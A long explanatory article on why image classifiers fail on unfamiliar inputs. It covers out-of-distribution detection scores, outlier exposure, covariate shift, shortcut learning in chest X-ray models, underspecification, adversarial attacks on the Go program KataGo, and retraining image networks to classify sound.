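Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ scales each difference relative to the normal amount of variation. If one feature typically varies by about 10 and another, unrelated feature by about 1, a difference of 10 units adds 1 to the distance when it is in the first feature and 100 when it is in the second.

The formula assumes that the features of every label form a cloud of the same shape around their average. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption by comparing the new picture with individual training pictures:

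$$d_j(x) = \lVert h - h_{(j)} \rVert$$

Here $h_{(j)}$ is the feature list of the $j$-th closest training photograph. The drawback of this method is that it needs about 10 gigabytes of memory to store 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

None of these scores is best for every kind of input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares several on ResNet-50, using three collections of images the classifier was not trained for. The average AUROC was 0.852 for softmax confidence, 0.895 for energy and 0.743 for Mahalanobis distance. But on photographs of textures, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than energy (0.898 against 0.887).

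Shah tested a small network that sorts photographs of apple leaves by disease. Scoring inputs by energy instead of softmax confidence made little difference, but a nearest-neighbour distance between features distinguished flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81. Shah gives two figures for softmax confidence on the same flowers, 0.415 and 0.58, both far lower. The features therefore held information, lost in the final probabilities, about whether an image was unlike the training data.

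### Training for low confidence

Instead of choosing a better score, builders can train the network to be unsure about foreign pictures. Hein and colleagues proposed a method called CEDA, short for confidence enhancing data augmentation, which adds a penalty for confidence on noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second is a penalty for a noise picture $z$, and it is smallest when every label gets the same probability. The constant $\lambda$, which was 1 in the experiments, balances the two terms. Half the pictures in each training batch were noise.

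Even after CEDA training, small changes to a noise picture can restore the classifier's high confidence. To address this, a second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), alters each noise picture during training. It takes 40 small steps towards higher confidence, then applies the penalty to the resulting picture.

Trained with either CEDA or ACET, a network for classifying photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles detected plain noise perfectly. On noise altered to raise confidence, AUROC was 0.032 with CEDA and 0.999 with ACET. Among real pictures, detection improved for house numbers, where AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.978 with CEDA and 0.981 with ACET, but not for photographs of 100 other kinds of object, where it stayed at about 0.85. Accuracy on the original task barely changed. As the theorem about such networks implies, ACET didn't remove the runaway confidence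 on scaled-up inputs, but the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Outlier exposure uses real pictures of other things in place of noise. Its extra term for an outlier picture $x'$ is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

With five labels, this loss is 1.61 when all the probabilities are equal and 3.69 when the network gives one label 96% and the others 1% each. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the probabilities towards equality.

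Shah tried this and several alternatives on the apple-leaf network, using 1,600 varied photographs as outliers. One alternative, energy fine-tuning, trains the existing network further so that leaf images get low energy and outliers get high energy. Another replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, so all the labels can get low probabilities at once. The table gives AUROC on pictures that none of the networks had trained on as outliers.

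| Method | Trained with outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "none of these" label | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Softmax confidence did worse than chance at detecting cars, which Shah had expected to be easy because they look nothing like leaves. This result comes from one small network and one narrow task, but it shows that a detector can miss inputs a person would find obviously out of place.

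The "none of these" label was probably near-perfect largely because the task is narrow, and almost any other photograph differs from an apple leaf in similar ways. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, got a much weaker result from a network that told keyboards from porcupines. They trained its extra label on cups and skyscrapers. The label worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

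They also found that training a network to be unsure about unusual pictures, as outlier exposure does, lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the objects it was supposed to recognise.

Fitting a detector to some foreign pictures in advance can also make it look better than it is. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear rule to tell the features of ImageNet pictures from those of foreign ones. On new pictures from the same foreign collection, its AUROC averaged 0.989. When they fitted the rule only to the other foreign collections, the average fell to 0.917. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score fitted without any foreign pictures. The rule had largely learned to recognise particular collections. Using a designated validation collection to choose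 a single constant did not inflate the results in this way.

A developer who expects spectrograms could include them among the outliers. Lee and Kang's results suggest that this would help much less in detecting other, unexpected kinds of input.

### When foreign pictures look more likely than familiar ones

Another approach is to model the pictures themselves, without labels. A generative model can learn to estimate the density $p(x)$, often called the likelihood, which is high where training pictures are concentrated. Flagging pictures with a low likelihood can miss foreign ones. According to Shah, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that deep generative models can assign anomalously high likelihoods to foreign data. Li and colleagues cite further work in which foreign pictures received higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

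This can happen even when the model is exactly right. Imagine pictures made of 150,528 independent values, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the density is then

$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$$

The picture with the highest density has every value at zero, a flat field of average colour. Sampling practically never produces it, because the sum of squares for a real sample is nearly always close to 150,528. If a different source produces pictures with half the contrast, so that the standard deviation is 0.5, their sum of squares is about 37,600, and the model assigns them a density about $e^{56{,}000}$ times that of its own training pictures. Photographs aren't independent noise, but the example shows that the density at a point can be very high even though the region around it is so small that samples hardly ever fall there.

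Li and colleagues make a more general objection. The probability that a picture is foreign depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign})/p(x)$, and a model of familiar pictures provides only the denominator. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar values cluster around 0 and foreign values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar values far below zero has an AUROC of about 0.92, because it ranks larger numbers as stranger and the foreign values do tend to be larger. Li and colleagues also found that when generative models of celebrity faces fit the faces better, they didn't consistently get better at detecting other photographs.

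### Near and far inputs in OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of tests because researchers had been reporting results on whichever collections suited their methods. It divides pictures a classifier was not trained for into near inputs, which show new kinds of object in a similar style of picture, and far inputs, which also differ visibly in style. For a network trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing on a plain background are near, and photographs of landscapes are far. A spectrogram given to a photo classifier would be far, though the OpenOOD collections don't include spectrograms.

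*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors on several ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the best detector's result for each foreign collection on EVA02-L, a strong network that was also trained on a larger set of images. These results overstate what a builder could expect, because the builder wouldn't know in advance which detector would do best.

| Foreign pictures | Group | AUROC | Foreign pictures accepted |
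|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | Far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| Varied objects (OpenImage-O) | Far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| Other objects (NINCO) | Near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| Other objects (SSB-hard) | Near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet pictures (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | Near, not in OpenOOD | 0.842 | 65.0% |

The last row shows results for the new collection of 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that fit none of the 1,000 labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. The best detector for this network still accepts almost two thirds of these pictures as familiar.

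Near inputs are generally harder to reject than far ones, but not always. Textures, which are far inputs, were harder to reject than the near collection NINCO. In *AOE* (2026), softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.803 for near inputs and 0.778 for far ones. In contrast, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for near photographs and more than 0.999 for handwritten digits, using a CLIP-based detector with the same 100 labels.

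Classifiers that take their labels as text allow another kind of detector. The builder adds a list of names for things outside the label set and measures how much of the picture's total similarity goes to the real labels:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_k a(x, t_k)}{\sum_k a(x, t_k) + \sum_m a(x, u_m)}$$

Here $t_k$ are the features of the real labels, $u_m$ those of the added names, and $a$ is the exponential of the scaled similarity between picture and text. A low share means the picture fits the added names better.

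Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 photographs with SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. Without added names, the best detector accepted 71.8% of them. Adding 5,000 dictionary words reduced this to 68.9%, and adding close relatives of each label, generated by a language model, reduced it to 51.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the foreign objects, the model accepted only 6.0%. The model's features were good enough to reject most of the photographs, but the right words were hard to think of beforehand. Someone who expected sound could add "spectrogram" to the list, although no published test appears to show how well that works.

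### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. Feature distances measure whether a picture's features are unusual, while confidence and energy measure, roughly, whether the network is uncertain about the label. None of these scores measures whether the picture came from a different source, and training a classifier only on familiar pictures does not reward it for learning to tell.

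To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. Cats and dogs look different, but the network's training had never required it to separate them. Features for fur or legs would be enough to distinguish a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

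A network with 1,000 labels has to learn many more distinctions than one with three. Li and colleagues tested how much information larger networks keep by training a linear rule to separate familiar from foreign pictures using the network's features. An ordinary detector can't do this because it has no foreign examples. Even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the rule fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult near collection. They call this error irreducible. The result strictly applies only to linear rules, though Lee and Kang found that a small neural network did scarcely better than a linear rule on ImageNet features (0.991 against 0.989).

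A second source of error is that irrelevant differences obscure useful ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful directions in the features raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped detect one collection of foreign inputs made others harder to detect, so a builder can't choose them without knowing what kind of foreign inputs the classifier will receive.

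Confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is foreign for other reasons. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so a network may reasonably assign none of them a high probability. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with foreign ones, AUROC was only around 0.6. Foreign pictures can also produce a confident answer. On the "striped" pictures in the textures collection, all the logit-based scores they tested performed at about chance. This result may be the most relevant to sound, because spectrograms of music also contain parallel lines.

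### Predicting errors with CANARY

A builder could reply that a detector that rejects 98.8% of unfamiliar plants is worth installing even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. A more cautious defence is that combining scores should at least do no harm. Recent evidence for this comes from the related task of predicting when a classifier's label is wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents a method for this task called CANARY.

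CANARY removes the 512 main directions of variation from a picture's features, because these mostly repeat what the confidence already captures. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training picture with the predicted label. It then converts confidence and distance into percentiles, $s_m$ and $s_r$, by comparing them with correctly classified pictures, and combines them:

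$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

The method sets the weight $w$ using ordinary validation images, so it needs no examples of inputs the classifier was not trained for. For the main ImageNet networks, $w$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence was the dominant part.

The tests covered five networks, each under 77 conditions: 15 types of image corruption at five strengths each, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and a collection of artistic renditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases on a measure of how well a score ranks wrong answers below right ones. By AUROC, it did so in 379 cases and scored at most 0.0002 lower in the rest.

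Adding CANARY to confidence is safe, but the gains were small. Of the three networks for which Shin and Kim give full comparisons, average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on one and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the weakest.

It also does a different job from an OOD detector. Every picture in these tests had a correct label available, and the task was to predict whether the network had chosen it, whereas a spectrogram of thunder has no correct label. Shin and Kim stress this difference. They found that an improved Mahalanobis distance predicted errors on the widely used network ViT-B/16 with an AUROC of 0.456, which is worse than chance. But on another version of that network, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the same score was the best of 21 at rejecting foreign pictures at the 95% threshold.

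CANARY might flag spectrograms whose features lie far from those of the predicted label, but it would miss any whose features are typical of that label. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation, which matches the overlap between cats and dogs.

### When foreign inputs are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a classifier receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are foreign, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 900 correct alarms and $0.05 \times 999{,}000 = 49{,}950$ false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

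$$\frac{900}{900 + 49{,}950} \approx 0.018$$

or under 2%. The 5% is what a builder gets by setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures, as most published comparisons do.

Catching all 1,000 foreign inputs would barely help, because under 2% of the alarms would still be correct. If the detector caught 900, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct, and a threshold that strict would let more foreign inputs through. Whether 50,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Asking a user for another photograph is easy, but sending every case to a specialist would be expensive.

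Foreign inputs are much easier to notice when they arrive together. If a misconfigured program starts sending spectrograms to the classifier, and the detector catches them at the same 90% rate, it will flag about 180 of the next 200 inputs, compared with about 10 of 200 ordinary photographs. Each alarm on its own is weak evidence, but on a busy system a count of recent alarms would reveal the fault within minutes.

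## Failures on images that differ from the training images

When an image classifier labels a spectrogram "goldfish", anyone who knows the input was a sound can see that the label is wrong. A pneumonia detector given a chest X-ray from a hospital outside its training data may also be wrong, for a similar reason: it relies on features that were useful in its training images. But it returns the same kind of score as for any other X-ray, so the error can't be detected from the output alone.

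### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The images a classifier receives can differ from its training distribution in two ways. In covariate shift, they look different but the same labels still apply, as when a classifier trained on photographs of goldfish gets a drawing of one. The frequency of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. In semantic shift, the images show things that aren't in the label set. A spectrogram of thunder involves both shifts, because it looks different from the training images and thunder isn't in the label set.

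Rejecting an image under semantic shift loses no correct answers, because every label is wrong. Under covariate shift, the classifier may still be right about most images, so a detector that rejected them all would discard correct answers. Engineers therefore want to know how much accuracy the classifier loses under covariate shift.

Several variants of the ImageNet test measure this loss. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses three of them (V2, C and A) as examples of covariate shift, which it also calls feature shift. The descriptions below are based on *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).

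| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by a procedure similar to the original one |
| ImageNet-C | The original test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs from 200 categories that are hard for models such as ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet-R | About 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions from 200 categories |
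| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 categories |

ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A partly because the collection consists of pictures that such networks tend to misclassify. ImageNet-C is a fairer test of ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise, and newer models do much better on it than its reputation for difficulty suggests. *LAION-C* (2025) lists 40 models that classify at least 60% of ImageNet-C correctly. For comparison, ResNet-50 classifies 76% to 81% of undamaged photographs correctly. An enormous collection of web images probably includes many blurred and noisy ones, so this damage may no longer be unfamiliar to a model trained on such a collection. *LAION-C* therefore introduces stranger distortions, and the same 40 models' scores vary more widely on those.

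Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, still have this problem. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots.

### What low error on the training images guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a classifier's error on one source of data implies about its error on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. The old email is the source and the new user's email is the target. For a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, they proved that

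$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \frac{1}{2}\, d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same for the target. The term $d(D_S, D_T)$ is a distance between the two distributions of inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single rule for both sources, adding together its error on each:

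$$\lambda = \min_{h'} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h') \right]$$

Suppose the spam filter misclassifies 5% of the old email, half the distance is 0.10, and the best single rule misclassifies 1% of the old email and 3% of the new email. The filter's error on the new email is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19.

Any two rules that the classifier's design allows disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules.

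The proof compares $h$ with the best single rule, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, the rate at which they disagree is at most $\frac{1}{2}d$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these bounds to the error of $h^*$ on the target gives the result.

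Labels for the target are often missing, but an engineer can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance. The full theorem adds a term for the error in this estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow. The bound covers more than covariate shift because the correct labels can follow different rules in the source and the target. If no rule does well on both, $\lambda$ is large, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

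The theorem covers only sources that share one pair of labels, so strictly it doesn't apply to photographs and sounds. Extending the same reasoning to longer lists of labels doesn't give a useful bound either. If the rules can only output ImageNet's object names and the correct answers are "thunder" and "doorbell", every rule has a target error of 1. That makes $\lambda$ at least 1, so the theorem shows only that the classifier's error rate is at most 100%.

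Adding sound labels to the list would let some rule do well on both sources, so $\lambda$ could become small, but the distance would still be a problem. If one rule answers "yes" to every spectrogram and "no" to every photograph, and another always answers "no", they disagree on all the spectrograms and none of the photographs, so half the distance is 1. A network could almost certainly learn to tell spectrograms from photographs, so the bound would again place no useful limit on the error.

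### Shortcut learning

The bound allows for a large loss on new images but doesn't explain what goes wrong inside a classifier. One common explanation is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more challenging conditions.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow this pattern. When the stars and moons swap places or appear elsewhere, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned to use the object's position instead of its shape.

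At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one based on position, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules pass a test set drawn from the same source, so the results can't show which one the network learned. Resizing the objects would expose the pixel-counting rule, and moving them would expose the position rule. An image network that applies the same filters across the whole image, such as ResNet-50, can't easily learn the position rule.

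Larger networks take less obvious shortcuts. They can recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass was a good clue in the training photographs. They also rely heavily on texture, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more photographs doesn't remove such clues, since most of the added cows will also be standing on grass.

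Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Chest X-rays provide the clearest evidence that a shortcut can distort a practical test. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained three versions of it to recognise pneumonia and eight other findings: one on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient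 appeared in both the training and test data.

The table gives AUROC, here for ranking X-rays with pneumonia above those without it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site did significantly worse at the other. They also scored lower in Indiana than at the site where they were trained, but those differences could be due to chance because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

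The network trained on both sites got an AUROC of 0.931 when Zech and colleagues tested it on a mixture of X-rays from both, far better than its score at either site separately. The higher score makes sense because 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. In the mixture, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

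A network can use an X-ray's source as a clue only if it can identify that source, so the researchers trained one to do that. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token wouldn't have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

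Shortcuts also existed within a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

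To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the trouble, they built sets of 20,000 patients in which they controlled it. Half of each set came from each site, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the results:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC on the same two sites | AUROC in Indiana |
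|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the two sites it was trained on. With unequal rates, it scored much higher on the training sites but lower in Indiana. Someone choosing between these networks by their scores on the training sites would pick the one that did worst in Indiana.

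The loss matters more in practice than a fall in AUROC suggests. Zech and colleagues set each test's threshold to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At that setting, the network trained on both sites wrongly flagged about 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the mixed test and 77% in Indiana.

Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the loss in performance between sites may therefore come from a difference in what counted as pneumonia rather than from covariate shift.

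The hospital results also show how loose the Ben-David bound can be. Because a network can tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai X-rays with so few mistakes, half the distance between them is above 0.999. The bound therefore allows almost any error rate, as it does for photographs and sounds, yet the pneumonia detectors kept much of their accuracy at the other site.

Other medical networks vary in how well they work on new data. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a network for lung scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another collection. A breast-cancer detector trained entirely on British data also worked on American data, according to *CheXpedition* (2020). The same paper cites a review in which only 6% of studies of medical-imaging AI had tested their systems on outside data, so for most systems of that period nobody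 knew whether they would work on such data.

### Networks that pass the same test and fail differently

If a shortcut works better than the intended rule on the training data, as hospital of origin did here, networks will tend to learn it every time they are trained. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a separate problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the ordinary test. Something as arbitrary as the random starting weights may determine which one an engineer gets.

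A classifier with two features shows how this happens. Suppose its score is

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ measures whether the outline looks like a goldfish and $x_2$ whether the colour is orange. If every training picture has $x_1 = x_2$, all weights that add up to 1 give identical scores. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. Shown a black goldfish, for which $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, these three classifiers give scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Nothing in the training pictures or in a test drawn from them favours the first.

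D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by training the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed. They confirm that the trained networks do equally well on the ordinary test, then compare them on stress tests. One type of stress test measures accuracy separately for different groups, such as skin types. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, like ImageNet-C or ObjectNet, a set of object photographs collected by a different procedure. A third changes one thing about an input that shouldn't affect the output and checks whether the output changes.

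"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compared copies of a model that were trained the same way and scored about equally on the ordinary test. The copies diverged on stress tests in all the areas studied, including computer vision, medical imaging and language. If the only problem were a misleading clue in the data, all the copies should get worse by about the same amount. Their differences show that the ordinary test leaves important behaviour undetermined. The fooling pictures evolved on one copy of AlexNet also support this, since another copy gave many of them a different label.

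A hospital that has carefully tested one copy of a network therefore can't assume that a retrained copy with the same accuracy will behave the same way. But D'Amour and colleagues found that adding requirements to rule out the bad solutions need not reduce accuracy on the original task, so a more reliable network need not be less accurate on ordinary images.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The board game Go is useful for testing whether these failures disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task, because its rules are fixed and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the tests below, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of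 positions it examines is measured in visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. A simple rule restricting when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

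The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo usually predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before the capture.

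The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

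Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and also tested two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to beat the adversary. For the other, they replaced KataGo's image-style filters with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often a newly trained or retrained adversary won. The 27% figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work.

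| KataGo network and defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, practice on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round network, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it was built for, but none stopped new variants. The December 2023 network also had a quite different weakness, in which it gave away two stones for no reason. An attack that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits. There seem to be no published tests of networks later than May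 2024, so KataGo may have improved since.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only against opponents like itself may rarely see rings of this kind, much as a photo classifier rarely sees a cow on a beach during training. The comparison is limited because the adversary searched for KataGo's weaknesses, whereas images from a new hospital aren't chosen to make a classifier fail. KataGo's losses show how badly it can play, but they are little guide to how often it would fail against an ordinary opponent.

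*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides a little evidence from another game, a computer card game. It compared programs that were closely matched when they played each other. Their results differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them, although this comes from a single training run for each.

### Do people do any better?

People also misread unfamiliar things, so a failure on strange images isn't by itself a sign that a machine lacks something people have. The best models now do better than people on some distortions. *LAION-C* tested both on the same altered pictures and reports that models did much better than people when parts of the picture were covered. Newer families of models also did much better than people on pictures overlaid with a chequerboard. The paper infers that the models use different features from those people use.

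People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues cite studies in which missing context worsened people's answers much less than a network's. The comparison is unresolved for X-rays because Zech and colleagues didn't ask radiologists to read the same images. Radiologists also use a patient's history, which the network never received.

The ring shapes that beat each new version of the Go program KataGo vary in size and in what they enclose, but Tseng and colleagues judge all of them easy for a person to handle. They note that a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation, whereas KataGo played thousands of practice games on such positions and still lost to the next variant.

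## Retraining image networks to classify sound

An engineer can teach an image network to name sounds by giving it a new list of answers and training it further on labelled spectrograms, a process known as fine-tuning. To switch ResNet-50 from 1,000 objects to 50 sounds, the engineer replaces the 2,049,000 numbers in its last layer with 102,450 random ones. The other 23.5 million numbers, all learned from photographs, are kept as the starting point for the new training. If they were useless for sound, starting the whole network from random numbers would work just as well.

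### Starting from photographs or from random numbers

Kamalesh Palanisamy, Dipika Singhania and Angela Yao made this comparison in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*. They retrained three networks that had learned from ImageNet photographs (DenseNet, ResNet and Inception) on three collections of sound. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 everyday sounds, such as birdsong and car horns. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 short clips of ten city sounds, and GTZAN has 1,000 30-second clips of music in ten genres.

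The researchers filled the networks' three colour channels with three log-mel spectrograms of the same recording, made with frames of 25, 50 and 100 milliseconds. The shortest frames gave finer detail in time, and the longest gave finer detail in pitch. In preliminary tests on a small network, using three different spectrograms worked better than copying one into all three channels.

They then trained each network starting from random weights and from weights learned on images. The networks that started from random weights got 450 passes through the data and the others only 70, so a lack of training time probably doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

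| Network | Starting weights | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K | GTZAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Photographs | 91.16% | 85.14% | 91.39% |
| DenseNet | Random | 72.50% | 76.32% | 88.50% |
| ResNet | Photographs | 90.65% | 84.76% | 91.09% |
| ResNet | Random | 67.40% | 73.26% | 87.90% |
| Inception | Photographs | 87.34% | 84.37% | 90.00% |
| Inception | Random | 64.50% | 75.24% | 86.30% |

Averaging the outputs of five retrained DenseNets raised the ESC-50 score to 92.89%.

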